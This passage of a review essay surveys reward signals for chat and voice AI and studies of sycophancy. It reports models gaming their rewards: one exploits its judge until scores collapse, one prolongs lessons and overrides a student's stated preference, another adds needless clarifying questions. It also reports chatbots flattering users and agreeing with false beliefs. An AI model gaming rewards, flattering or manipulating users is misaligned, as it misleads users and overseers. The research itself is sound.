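| Turing reward | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

A perfect simulator should score 0.50, because its replies would be as likely to seem real as the user's own, but the paper treats 0.57 as the best result for chat. A score reliably above 0.50 suggests that the model exaggerates what people expect a user to sound like. The models trained by imitation and on similarity scored closer to 0.50, though they aren't necessarily better simulators, since different faults can cancel out. Still, the Turing reward's advantage depends on counting exaggeration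 as success. On Reddit, its score was 0.50, and it did about as well as the similarity reward.

The researchers also report that the Turing reward outperformed a likelihood reward based on the work of Gandhi and colleagues. This isn't strong evidence against likelihood training, because they removed the part of the method that directly raises the probability of the real reply and rewarded only the reasoning. They did this because it made training more stable. They also compared this version with the others using only LLM judges and left it out of the test with people.

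### Whether people want a human-sounding assistant

A simulated patient or user has to sound like a person, but an assistant doesn't. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human the tone of a text is by comparing how likely it is after "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is after "it said", according to GPT-2:

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{he said } s) + P(\text{she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}$$

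On a measure of human-like tone, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples in which users or annotators had chosen between replies to the same prompt. The preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average.

A smaller user study suggests some reasons. People felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies wordier and less informative. They also found it misleading for a program to claim it could imagine a feeling. Cheng and colleagues then used DPO to make a model's tone less human-like. They report that the model maintained its performance and that annotators preferred the new replies, which contained more information for their length and were more honest about what a language model can do.

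The large comparison is correlational, so the less human-like reply may often have won because it was also more complete or accurate. The retrained model is better evidence, although DPO could have changed more than the tone. Someone who has had a bad day might also welcome a warmer tone than someone who just wants to know the capital of Malawi. In the study, human-like tone was associated with warmth and social closeness. Cheng and colleagues treat these as risks because other research has linked them to over-reliance and emotional dependence, but they are also much of what people look for in a friend.

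*HumT DumT* and *HAL* also measure different things. "Happy to help!" has a very human-like tone by *HumT DumT*'s measure, because it implies a speaker with feelings. By *HAL*'s measure, it probably sounds like a machine. When Hasan and colleagues asked 55 participants how they had identified the less human patient, 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality, and 22 mentioned brevity as a sign of a person. Users might therefore dislike an assistant's pleasantries but still enjoy a short, casual reply.

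*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) separates the two judgements more directly. One hundred annotators compared AI answers with answers people had posted online. They judged the ordinary AI answers less human-like in 93.3 per cent of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4 per cent. Annotators made both judgements on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. Still, many people preferred an answer they believed a machine had written.

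In the same experiment, answers from the paper's own method seemed more human than the real ones in 31.1 per cent of comparisons, far more often than ordinary AI answers did, and annotators preferred them in 67.4 per cent. This gives some support to the other side, since the more human-like AI answers were also more popular. However, the method may have improved other things too, and its lead over a simpler method was within the margin of error.

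People seem to care more about naturalness when the machine has a face and a voice. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 38 of 54 participants mentioned natural or relatable conversation when explaining which animated character they liked best. But the researchers had designed every character to look and sound human, so nobody could choose one that was pleasant and openly artificial. When the characters replied within 1.5 seconds, adding human touches (a thinking gesture and a spoken filler) made no significant difference to how people perceived them.

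Preferences may also vary between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that human-like design made people see a chatbot as more human, but that its effects on engagement and trust differed around the world. A single reward for human-likeness would then suit some users and put off others.

### Predicting people, passing for one and being good company

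Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. A model that predicts people well should give a high probability to "yes", and some to "I burn in ten minutes" and to ignoring the question, roughly matching how often people respond in each way. A model trained to pass for a person can give the same convincing answer every time. A chatbot that is good to talk to should probably mention that it has no skin, which would immediately reveal that it isn't a person.

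Likelihood training is best suited to predicting what people will say. It gives full credit to boring and rude replies when people really give them, which is right for simulating users but wrong for a companion. It can also bring back the problem Li and colleagues started with, because people often say "I don't know".

A model meant to pass for a person should be tested against real people, with a target of 50 per cent. Most of the traits that raise the HAL score, such as typos and impatience, suit this purpose but have little to do with whether anyone enjoys the conversation. A model that can pass for a particular person can also impersonate them, a danger that Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their simulators.

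Sounding human is only a proxy for what matters in a chatbot meant to be good company, and the evidence for it is weak. People enjoyed talking to See and colleagues' most engaging model almost as much as to a human partner, although it seemed much less human. Zhang and colleagues wanted a good companion but rewarded their chatbot for passing as a person, a reward it could earn in full by talking like someone bored and distracted.

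## Rewards from learned judges of text and speech

Developers can ask a language model whether a reply sounds human, is kind, is relevant or is too long. Instead of listing words to count, they write a *rubric*, a description of what makes a reply good. This avoids the worst faults of the early formulas. A capable model would identify "Where did you say to me?" as nonsense, although it got full marks from the question formula.

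The judge's score is still a proxy, so developers need to *calibrate* it. People rate a sample of replies, and developers rewrite the rubric or retrain the judge until its scores match those ratings well enough. They usually set the standard by how often people agree with one another. If two people prefer the same reply 70 per cent of the time, a judge that matches a person's choice 70 per cent of the time predicts that choice about as well as a second person would. But that figure holds only for the sampled replies, and training changes the replies the model writes.

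### Nine attributes, checked every two weeks

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed account of a current judge. Beam is a large language model that anyone can download, and its conversational training uses a rubric with nine attributes:

| Attribute | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Handles sensitive matters responsibly without refusing too much |
| Correctness | Accurate, with the right degree of confidence |
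| Constraint following | Keeps to any explicit limits or format |
| Intent understanding | Grasps what the user wants, including what she left unsaid |
| Coverage | Deals with every relevant part of the request in enough depth |
| Proactivity | Anticipates needs without overstepping |
| Focus | No tangents, filler or repetition |
| Clarity | Well organised, without too much formatting |
| Tone | Not robotic, preachy, flattering or condescending |

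To calibrate the judge, annotators compared Beam's replies with those of another model, the *anchor*. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on every attribute and said which they preferred overall. Five annotators labelled each pair, and the final label was the mean of the three who agreed most. Reflection AI then searched automatically for the judge prompt that produced ratings closest to these labels. It reports that the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other. Some of that may come from the labelling method, because leaving out the two annotators who disagreed most removes real disagreement.

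Reflection AI collected new labels every two weeks, using 200 to 300 prompts and the latest versions of the model. With the early, weaker versions, coverage most influenced which reply people preferred. With later versions, focus mattered more. This makes sense because the main remaining complaint about complete replies is that they ramble. A judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding completeness after people began to want shorter replies.

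In training, Beam generated a group of replies to each prompt, and a judge compared each reply with a fixed anchor reply. The judge gave one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which was converted to a reward between 0 and 1. The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), makes replies more likely if they score above their group's average. Using the group's average also helps with a common bias of LLM judges, which tend to favour replies in one position in the prompt, either first or second. Reflection AI put the reply and the anchor in the same order throughout each group, so the bias affected every reply's score equally and subtracting the average removed it.

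The judge also preferred longer replies, so Reflection AI subtracted a penalty for length. After practising tasks such as customer service, in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information, Beam also began asking needless questions in other conversations. Reflection AI added one grader that penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and another that penalised withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. The more often a grader's warnings matched human labels, the more they reduced the reward. Jaques and colleagues, by contrast, had rewarded their model for every question.

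In the first version of this training, Beam's score on Reflection AI's own evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge, even though the judge was calibrated on human labels. Reflection AI switched to stronger judges and anchors and fixed the exploits it found, after which the score rose throughout training. The evaluation predicted that people would prefer Beam to GLM-5.2, a competing model, 56.5 per cent of the time, and human raters did so 56.3 per cent of the time. The match is encouraging, but if the raters saw about as many prompts as in a regular batch, some of it would be luck, because the margin of error would be around six points.

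Reflection AI also found a way to predict which habits a reward will spread. Suppose a habit appears in a share $\pi$ of replies, and these score $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives in their group. The log-odds $L$ of the habit then change at a rate of

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $k$ is a constant fitted on one earlier run. If $g$ is positive the habit spreads, and if it is negative the habit dies out. For the same $g$, the log-odds of a habit found in half of all replies grow about 25 times as fast as those of a habit found in 1 per cent. Developers can measure $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of replies before training starts, and Reflection AI used such predictions to suppress formulaic layouts and needless formatting. A similar equation for the reward itself predicted how much it would rise in 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79. But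 nobody can measure $g$ for an exploit that the model hasn't produced yet.

The nine attributes describe a good answer better than they describe a good conversational partner. In this part of the training, the prompts were general-knowledge and advice questions, and each conversation stopped at the user's first message, so the judge never scored Beam on whether it remembered what a user had said earlier.

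### Empathy from several points of view

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes its rubric from the *Empathy Cycle*, a psychological theory that Barrett-Lennard described in 1981. The cycle has three steps. A supporter grasps what another person is going through (*resonation*) and communicates that understanding (*expression*), and the other person perceives it (*reception*). One step can happen without the next. For example, the paraphrases that Weger and colleagues tested left students feeling no better understood.

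In PERM, the model first writes an analysis of the user's situation and feelings, then its reply. GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge. It scores the analysis for resonation and the reply for expression, and then takes the user's place to score how supported she would feel. A fourth score, from a *bystander*, covers clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery. With all scores between 0 and 1, the reward is

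$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} + 0.5\,(r_{\text{bys}} - 1).$$

The first part is a *harmonic mean*, which drops sharply if any one score is low. If resonation and expression both score 1 but reception scores only 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.5. A bystander score of 0.6 then takes off another 0.2. A warm reply that misses what the user needs, or a comforting one that rambles, therefore gets a low reward.

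The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,000 examples and tested it on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark of emotional intelligence with scores up to 100. Its score rose from 60.1 to 66.6, about 7 per cent higher than the 62.3 reached by the best alternative, training with a general-purpose reward model. The paper's abstract claims a gain of over 10 per cent over the best existing methods, but in these results that is the gain over the model before training. All seven of the more specific scores, including warmth and depth of insight, also rose.

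EQ-Bench3 also relies on an LLM judge, so its scores show only that one LLM judge approves of what a model learned from another. A third version of Qwen, trained on empathetic replies written by people, scored just 38.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the variety and noise in those replies, but perhaps the judge undervalues the plain way people comfort each other. The better evidence is a blinded user study in which over 70 per cent of participants preferred PERM, though people can prefer a reply without feeling understood by it.

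PERM departs from the theory at the last step, where a model guesses how a person would receive the reply. In the paper's main example, a mother named Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. PERM's reply calls such moments a little bittersweet, and a model playing Emily answers that she is tired from looking after the children and feels understood, though her message didn't mention being tired. The rubric calls for hidden feelings like this, and gives fatigue beneath surface calm as an example. Some parents would be grateful for that reply, but one who was enjoying the quiet might feel misread. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) extends the four scores with information about the individual user, which should make such guesses better informed.

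### Dividing one rating among many turns

Often the person in the conversation gives only a single rating at the end, so a developer has to work out which turns contributed to it. The conversation-length formula used by Jaques and colleagues divided the credit among turns by position alone. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide it.

The ratings come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations that last about half an hour on average. Afterwards, each participant rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and one person's rating, and asked it to divide the rating into shares, one for each of the other person's utterances. In a second version, o3-mini also received descriptions of how the rater had reacted to each utterance. Software extracted these from the recordings, and they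 covered pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial expressions. A small reward model then learned to predict the shares from text alone, and the researchers used it to train Llama 2, so the finished chatbot needs only text.

The video can change how a question is scored. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. From the text alone, o3-mini gave the question neutral or slightly positive credit, presumably because asking shows interest. With the listener's reactions included, the credit was clearly negative. The question may have been a mistake that a formula that counts questions could not detect, or the listener's expression may have been misread, and only the listener could say which.

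A rating can be divided among utterances in endless ways that add up to the same total. If three utterances share a total of 8, they could get 5, −1 and 4, or 2, 2 and 4. The reward models trained on o3-mini's shares came much closer to the right totals than earlier methods, but this doesn't show that the right utterances got the credit. The researchers also checked whether the reward was higher for utterances that listeners met with a positive facial expression. The difference was 0.012 with the video cues and −0.001 without them, so the version with video cues had learned very little about listeners' expressions, and the text-only version had learned nothing.

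For the main test, 300 crowd workers read conversations and picked the models whose replies best met each criterion. These are some of the results for the video conversations and for ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations:

| Training of Llama 2 | Video: would talk to again | Video: sensible | Support: would talk to again | Support: sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 94.3% | 17.1% | 92.0% |
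| Older method with hand-written rules for facial cues | 23.3% | 87.0% | 31.1% | 92.0% |
| Rating divided using text | 20.0% | 93.7% | 31.1% | 83.0% |
| Rating divided using text, voice and face | 21.3% | 94.7% | 39.9% | 77.0% |

All three methods made people more willing to talk to the model again. On the video conversations, the older method scored highest on this measure and on connection and positivity. On the support conversations, the new methods did better but produced fewer sensible replies, with the share falling from 92 to 77 per cent in the version with video cues. Replies also became less specific. Training a model to leave people feeling positive may make it more pleasant but less sensible. The researchers trained each model only once, so another run might give different results, but the 15-point drop in sensible replies is large compared with the variation between parts of the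 test set.

The crowd workers only read the conversations, which may have favoured fluent machine replies. They chose the real human replies as best for connection only 6 per cent of the time. Many real replies in a video call are short sounds of agreement, which can be right for the listener but look worthless in writing.

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides ratings in a similar way for role-plays in which each character has a private goal. One model scores how well a character achieved its goal, and GPT-4o estimates how much each utterance contributed, from 0 to 1. If the outcome scored 9 out of 10, an utterance with a contribution of 0.5 gets 4.5. The researchers add scores for other qualities, such as maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. Models from different companies largely agree on which utterances mattered, with rank correlations above 0.7, but they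 could share the same mistakes if they learned from similar text.

According to an LLM judge, the trained model achieved its goals better than earlier models, scoring 8.31 on the full set of role-plays and 7.17 on a harder subset. But achieving a goal can conflict with treating the other person well. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal, and a reward for outcomes would favor that claim unless another score penalized it.

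### Scoring a reply by what comes later

Instead of dividing a rating after the conversation has ended, developers can simulate how it would continue. CollabLLM, a method from 2025, scores a reply by the expected quality of the whole conversation that follows. Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026), in *CollabSciReM*, write this as

$$R(m_j \mid s_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_f}\left[R^*(\tau \mid g)\right],$$

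where $m_j$ is the reply, $s_j$ the conversation so far, $g$ the user's goal, $\tau_f$ a possible continuation, $\tau$ the resulting conversation and $R^*$ its score. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially, so they look at most four turns ahead.

Suppose a user asks for help with a wedding speech. A judge that sees only the request and the reply will probably prefer a finished speech to "How do you know the couple?" A reward based on simulations of the rest of the conversation will be higher for the question if it leads to a good speech on the next turn, while the finished speech leads to three rounds of corrections. Unlike a bonus for question marks, this reward favours a question only if the answer turns out to be useful. It depends on the simulated user reacting as a real one would.

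Gaddipati and colleagues tested the general CollabLLM reward on conversations about scientific research. Using the same training data, they compared it with their own science-aware version, which adds scores for justification, logical flow and novelty. The general reward made replies shorter and, the researchers found, less rigorous. When replies were equally long, an LLM judge from a different company than the judge used in training preferred the science-aware version 65.3 per cent of the time. In a blind study, experts rated that version higher for novelty and reported fewer made-up claims.

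The science-aware reward added the missing qualities and fixed the problem the researchers had identified, but training with it made one model worse at another task. On MINT, a test of solving problems within five turns, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time before training, 43.4 per cent after training with the general reward, and 36.9 per cent after training with the science-aware one. A Qwen model improved with both.

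A look-ahead reward can also be about the user. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu, Jaques and colleagues (2025) reward a model for what each exchange reveals about the user. Their model plays a teacher, and another model plays a student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a third model estimates the probability of each preference. If the probability of the correct one rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the teacher earns a reward of 0.4. The teacher therefore benefits from asking how the student likes to learn, but earns almost nothing for repeating the question.

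The researchers also tried rewarding the probability itself at every turn, minus the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A teacher that has identified the preference with 90 per cent confidence then earns 0.4 on every further turn, or 4 over ten turns. Models trained this way learned to prolong lessons. If the reward is instead the change in probability at each turn, the total can't exceed the difference between the final and the initial probability, however long the lesson lasts.

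Gemini 1.5 Pro, an LLM judge, compared the results with a model trained without any curiosity reward. These are the percentages of comparisons that each new model won:

| Curiosity reward | Personalisation | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Rise in the log-probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| Probability at every turn | 63% | 40.5% |

The first reward greatly improved personalisation but harmed conversation quality. The second improved both, although it differs only in using a logarithm. According to a theorem that Wan and colleagues cite, adding this kind of change-based reward doesn't alter which policy is best. But the theorem applies to the best possible policy, which training may never reach, and the researchers gave curiosity a weight of 9. They also chose among saved versions of each model partly by conversation quality, which may have inflated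 those figures.

A third approach rewarded certainty, whether or not the estimate was correct. This led to what the researchers call "controlling behavior". In one lesson the student said she liked stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities, apparently to convince the third model that she was a hands-on learner. Rewarding accuracy avoids this, but the correct answer is available only because the student is simulated. These tests involved no people, so they don't show whether a real student would enjoy the attention or find it intrusive.

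### The shape of a conversation

All these judges base their scores on what the speakers say. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, tried to predict satisfaction without giving the predictor any of the text. Their method, TRACE, represents each turn of a conversation as an embedding, so the conversation becomes a path through a space where nearby points have similar meanings.

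TRACE uses this path to compute how much the model repeats itself, how abruptly the topic changes and how far the conversation drifts from the user's stated goal. It also uses the number of turns and the time between them, which don't depend on the path's shape. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees, learns to predict a satisfaction score from these measurements.

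The data came from about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant. Participants rated their own satisfaction on a five-point scale, and these ratings are a better check than the opinion of a stranger or another model. The researchers tested whether TRACE could identify the higher-rated conversation in each of 5,423 pairs from 76 users. For each user tested, they trained it only on the other users' conversations.

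| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| TRACE | 68.20% |
| LLM judge with the full text | 70.04% |
| Both combined | 80.17% |

The difference in accuracy between TRACE and the LLM judge could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), but combining them clearly helped. The two methods disagreed on 38.7 per cent of pairs. Given their accuracies, this implies that both were right on roughly half of all pairs and both wrong on only about 11 per cent, so knowing which to trust could improve accuracy a lot. TRACE did better on creative tasks (74.4 against 67.5 per cent), and the LLM judge did better on accessibility support (75.1 against 70.6 per cent), where users often state whether they are satisfied.

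The comparison slightly favours TRACE because TRACE was trained on other participants' ratings, while the researchers adjusted the LLM judge only through its prompt. An LLM judge trained on the same ratings might have done better alone, and adding TRACE to it might have helped less.

Satisfaction was about 0.08 points lower for each additional turn, so a reward for long conversations would have tended to favor less satisfying ones here. Users liked conversations best when the typical gap between turns was in a middle range. Drifting from the goal mattered much more in troubleshooting than in brainstorming.

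Gooding and Grefenstette propose TRACE as a reward, but they tested it on finished conversations and did not train a chatbot with it. A model in training could easily exploit some of the measurements. It could stay close to the user's goal by restating that goal in every reply, or avoid repetition by rewording the same useless apology. Earlier, See and colleagues found that forcing a chatbot's replies closer to the user's message made conversations worse.

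### Deciding when to speak

Typed messages arrive one at a time, but in speech, people overlap, hesitate and interrupt. A *full-duplex* voice system can listen while it speaks, so it has to decide when to talk as well as what to say. A transcript without timing can't show whether it spoke at the right moment. "Which day would you like?" is a good reply to "I'd like to book a table", but not if it interrupts the caller before she can name the day.

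The first timing rewards were simple rules. ORISE, a 2025 system, uses software that detects who is speaking and rewards the model for good turn-taking and responsiveness. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* that such rules ignore what the speakers say, so they could reward a voice assistant that takes its turns perfectly but talks nonsense.

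They begin by defining the events a judge has to recognise. A *pause* is a silence within one person's turn, and a *gap* is a silence between two people's turns. Speech that overlaps may be an interruption, or a *backchannel* such as "uh-huh", which shows attention without claiming the turn. Confusing these leads to four kinds of timing error:

- The system takes a pause for the end of the user's turn and barges in.
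- It takes a backchannel for an interruption and stops talking.
- It leaves too long a gap before replying.
- It keeps talking when the user really is trying to interrupt.

Content errors include replies that don't fit the conversation and forgetting what it was about after an interruption.

The judge processes both sides of the recording and writes one analysis of the content and one of the timing. It then gives a single score of 1 if both content and timing are acceptable and 0 otherwise. A developer can see from the analyses what went wrong, but a model in training receives only the score. Early in training, all the attempts in a group might fail. Each would then score 0, none would beat the average, and the model would learn nothing from them. Chen and colleagues recognise that the reward may be too sparse and suggest separate scores as a next step.

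They trained the judge mostly on 146 hours of synthetic conversation, in which they could plant errors at known moments, and added a few hundred real recordings. For the real recordings, human experts supplied the correct answers:

| Judge | New synthetic conversations | People talking to people | People talking to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 96.1% | 86.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 92.5% | 68.2% |
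| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 66.0% | 61.4% |

The synthetic results are impressive, but a judge of voice assistants has to work on people talking to machines. The test of this used only 44 recordings, and the trained judge got just four more right than GPT-4o. When the last stage of training included no real recordings, its accuracy on this test was just 56.8 per cent.

GPT-4o looks better on conversations between people because nearly all of those were good, and it tends to rate everything as good. The reported scores imply that it flagged only one of the few bad exchanges, while the trained judge flagged three. In another example, an assistant interrupted a user with a relevant remark. GPT-4o described the conversation as smooth, and Gemini called the transition natural.

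Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to train a voice system with this judge, so nobody knows whether better timing would make the content worse, or whether a system would learn to exploit the judge's errors. The definition of a good gap may also be too uniform, since a long silence that would be awkward between strangers can be comfortable between friends.

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained voice systems with four rewards, all from other models. Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, rated the words for coherence, relevance and fit with the conversation. An automatic estimator scored how natural the voice sounded. To measure intelligibility, a speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and the researchers counted the words that differed from the intended ones. A fourth model measured how close the emotion in the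 voice was to that of the person who gave the actual next reply in a recorded telephone call.

From these scores they built 165,700 pairs of better and worse replies and used them to train the system with DPO. For the three rewards that concern the voice, both replies in a pair had the same words, which prevents the system from improving its score for sounding natural by choosing easier sentences. The emotion reward has a weakness because it treats the recorded speaker as the standard even if that person sounded bored.

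Full-duplex systems are harder to reward because they produce speech in short blocks and start before the user's reaction is known. A block may contain only half a sentence, which is too little to rate for relevance. Arora and colleagues therefore rated the whole reply and summed the log-probabilities of its blocks, so that a preference for the reply adjusts the probability of every block.

Arora and colleagues report that training on one reward mainly improved the quality it measured, while training on all four together improved both the content and the naturalness of the voice. A system trained only to choose better words doesn't learn to sound better, though they don't describe one quality as harming another. They list turn-taking as part of conversational quality, but none of the four rewards measures it, so a system could do well on all of them and still talk over the user.

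## Whether the rewards track what people value

Developers usually check a judge or a reward model against people's ratings. This check is useful only if the ratings reflect what people want from a conversation, but the same person can give quite different ratings depending on when and how a researcher asks.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and it assures her that she did nothing wrong. Her *reaction of the moment* is to add a heart, and when the app asks for a quality rating, she gives the conversation seven out of seven. A month later, her *considered judgement* may be that the chatbot egged her on and that she would have preferred an honest answer. Whether the sisters are speaking again by then is an *effect* of the conversation, and it doesn't depend on her opinion of the chatbot.

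None of these four measures is the true reward. Considered judgement probably comes closest to what people value, because it draws on the most information, but people misremember and make excuses. Effects are harder to dispute, but somebody still has to decide which are good, since a reconciliation isn't a success if the sister is abusive.

Jaques and colleagues found that users reacted more warmly to the trained models but rated them lower. When models flatter users, reactions and ratings tend to agree, and the problems appear later.

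### Flattery and quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering replies affect people in a conflict. Two of the three experiments used disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

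The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered participants scored on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Participants | Sure of being right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

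In all three, a reward based on ratings would have favoured the replies that made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Flattered participants in the live chats also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery.

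The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took it as approval. They also measured what people said they were willing to do and did not check whether they did it. In the live chats, some participants may have been right to stand firm. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because other people had already judged them, but no real relationships were at stake.

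### Three weeks of flattery

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, because flattery matters most in those cases.

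After each session, people who used the flattering chatbot felt better, found the conversation more helpful and felt more understood than people who used the neutral one. The feeling of being understood also grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations. A company that compared the two chatbots by these ratings would have picked the flattering one, and collecting more ratings would have made it more confident in that choice.

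Yet over the same three weeks the flattered group was less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral group. Both groups spent about as much time with others. The neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the flattered group did so by only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends, who need things explained to them.

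The drop in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the four main outcomes the researchers chose in advance did not change detectably: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person. The fourth was the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family, which flattery narrowed by 0.37 points. The analysis that links the smaller gap to lower satisfaction is also correlational, because researchers cannot assign people to feel understood.

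Two studies in the same paper give some idea of how what people say they want compares with what they choose on the spot. In the first, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from a chatbot or from someone close to them. They valued understanding and reassurance much more from a person, but practical advice about equally from either. In the second, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without being told which was which, then picked one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

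People who were asked in the abstract cared less about being understood by a chatbot, but many who tried one chose it because they felt understood. These were different people answering different questions, so this is weak evidence that anyone would regret the choice. To find out, researchers would have to tell people what the flattering chatbot had been doing and let them choose again.

### Warmth and accuracy

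Training a chatbot to be warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real chatbot conversations and had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. People confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

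The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase of 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract must describe the worse cases, since the average increases for the four sets of questions range from 4.9 to 8.6 points.

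The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief with it. In the paper's example, a user says that she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models also did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model on one test, so the usual checks before a release could miss the problem.

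User ratings could also miss these errors, because a user whose mistake is confirmed has no reason to rate the reply lower. Someone other than the user therefore has to check accuracy. The study doesn't show whether users would have preferred the warm models, because they weren't asked, and the models learned by imitation rather than from a reward. But several of the rewards described earlier favor warmth, and at Meta an increase in hearts came with a lower helpfulness score.

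### When judges' scores predict people's choices

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores for empathy with people's choices. They asked 968 people to comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job. The judge scored each conversation, adding points when people encouraged the other party to say more, acknowledged feelings or showed understanding. It took points off when they gave unwanted advice, turned the conversation to themselves or brushed feelings aside.

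Another 150 people then read pairs of these conversations and picked the one that showed better empathic communication. How often they agreed with the judge depended on how far apart the scores were:

| Difference in the judge's scores | Readers who chose the higher-scoring conversation | Prediction of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

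The judge is therefore good at telling a kind conversation from a cold one but no better than chance on close pairs. For large differences, the curve, which uses all the comparisons, is less favourable than the observed figures. The paper also appears to overstate the effect of AI coaching, which raised people's scores by 2.9 points on average. It equates this gain with readers preferring the coached version about two thirds of the time, but its own curve gives about 58 per cent.

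Close pairs matter a lot in methods such as GRPO, because one model's replies to the same message are likely to be similar. When Kumar and colleagues had language models do the comforting, the conversations scored high but were far more alike than people's. Random mistakes on close pairs mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but if the judge consistently scores a stock phrase higher, training will make that phrase more common.

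The readers also took no part in the conversations, and a program played the person being comforted, so nobody in the experiment could report feeling heard. Huang and colleagues found that outside readers and conversation partners liked different speakers, so agreement with readers doesn't guarantee agreement with the person who needed comfort.

People can prefer one response in a direct comparison without rating it significantly higher. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 people go through a negotiation exercise with a virtual character that speaks 23 times after its greeting. For each turn, they saw one line by a professional writer and one by a language model, chose the line that fitted better, and later rated both. The average ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly, but in 20 of the 23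 turns, most people chose the writer's line.

The rating scales had only two to five steps, so two decent lines could get the same score, whereas choosing between them forced people to express even a slight preference. But the ratings showed the model's lines getting worse relative to the writer's as the conversation went on, a trend that the choices did not clearly show. A reward model trained on the ratings could therefore score lines differently from one trained on the choices, even though the same 38 people provided both.

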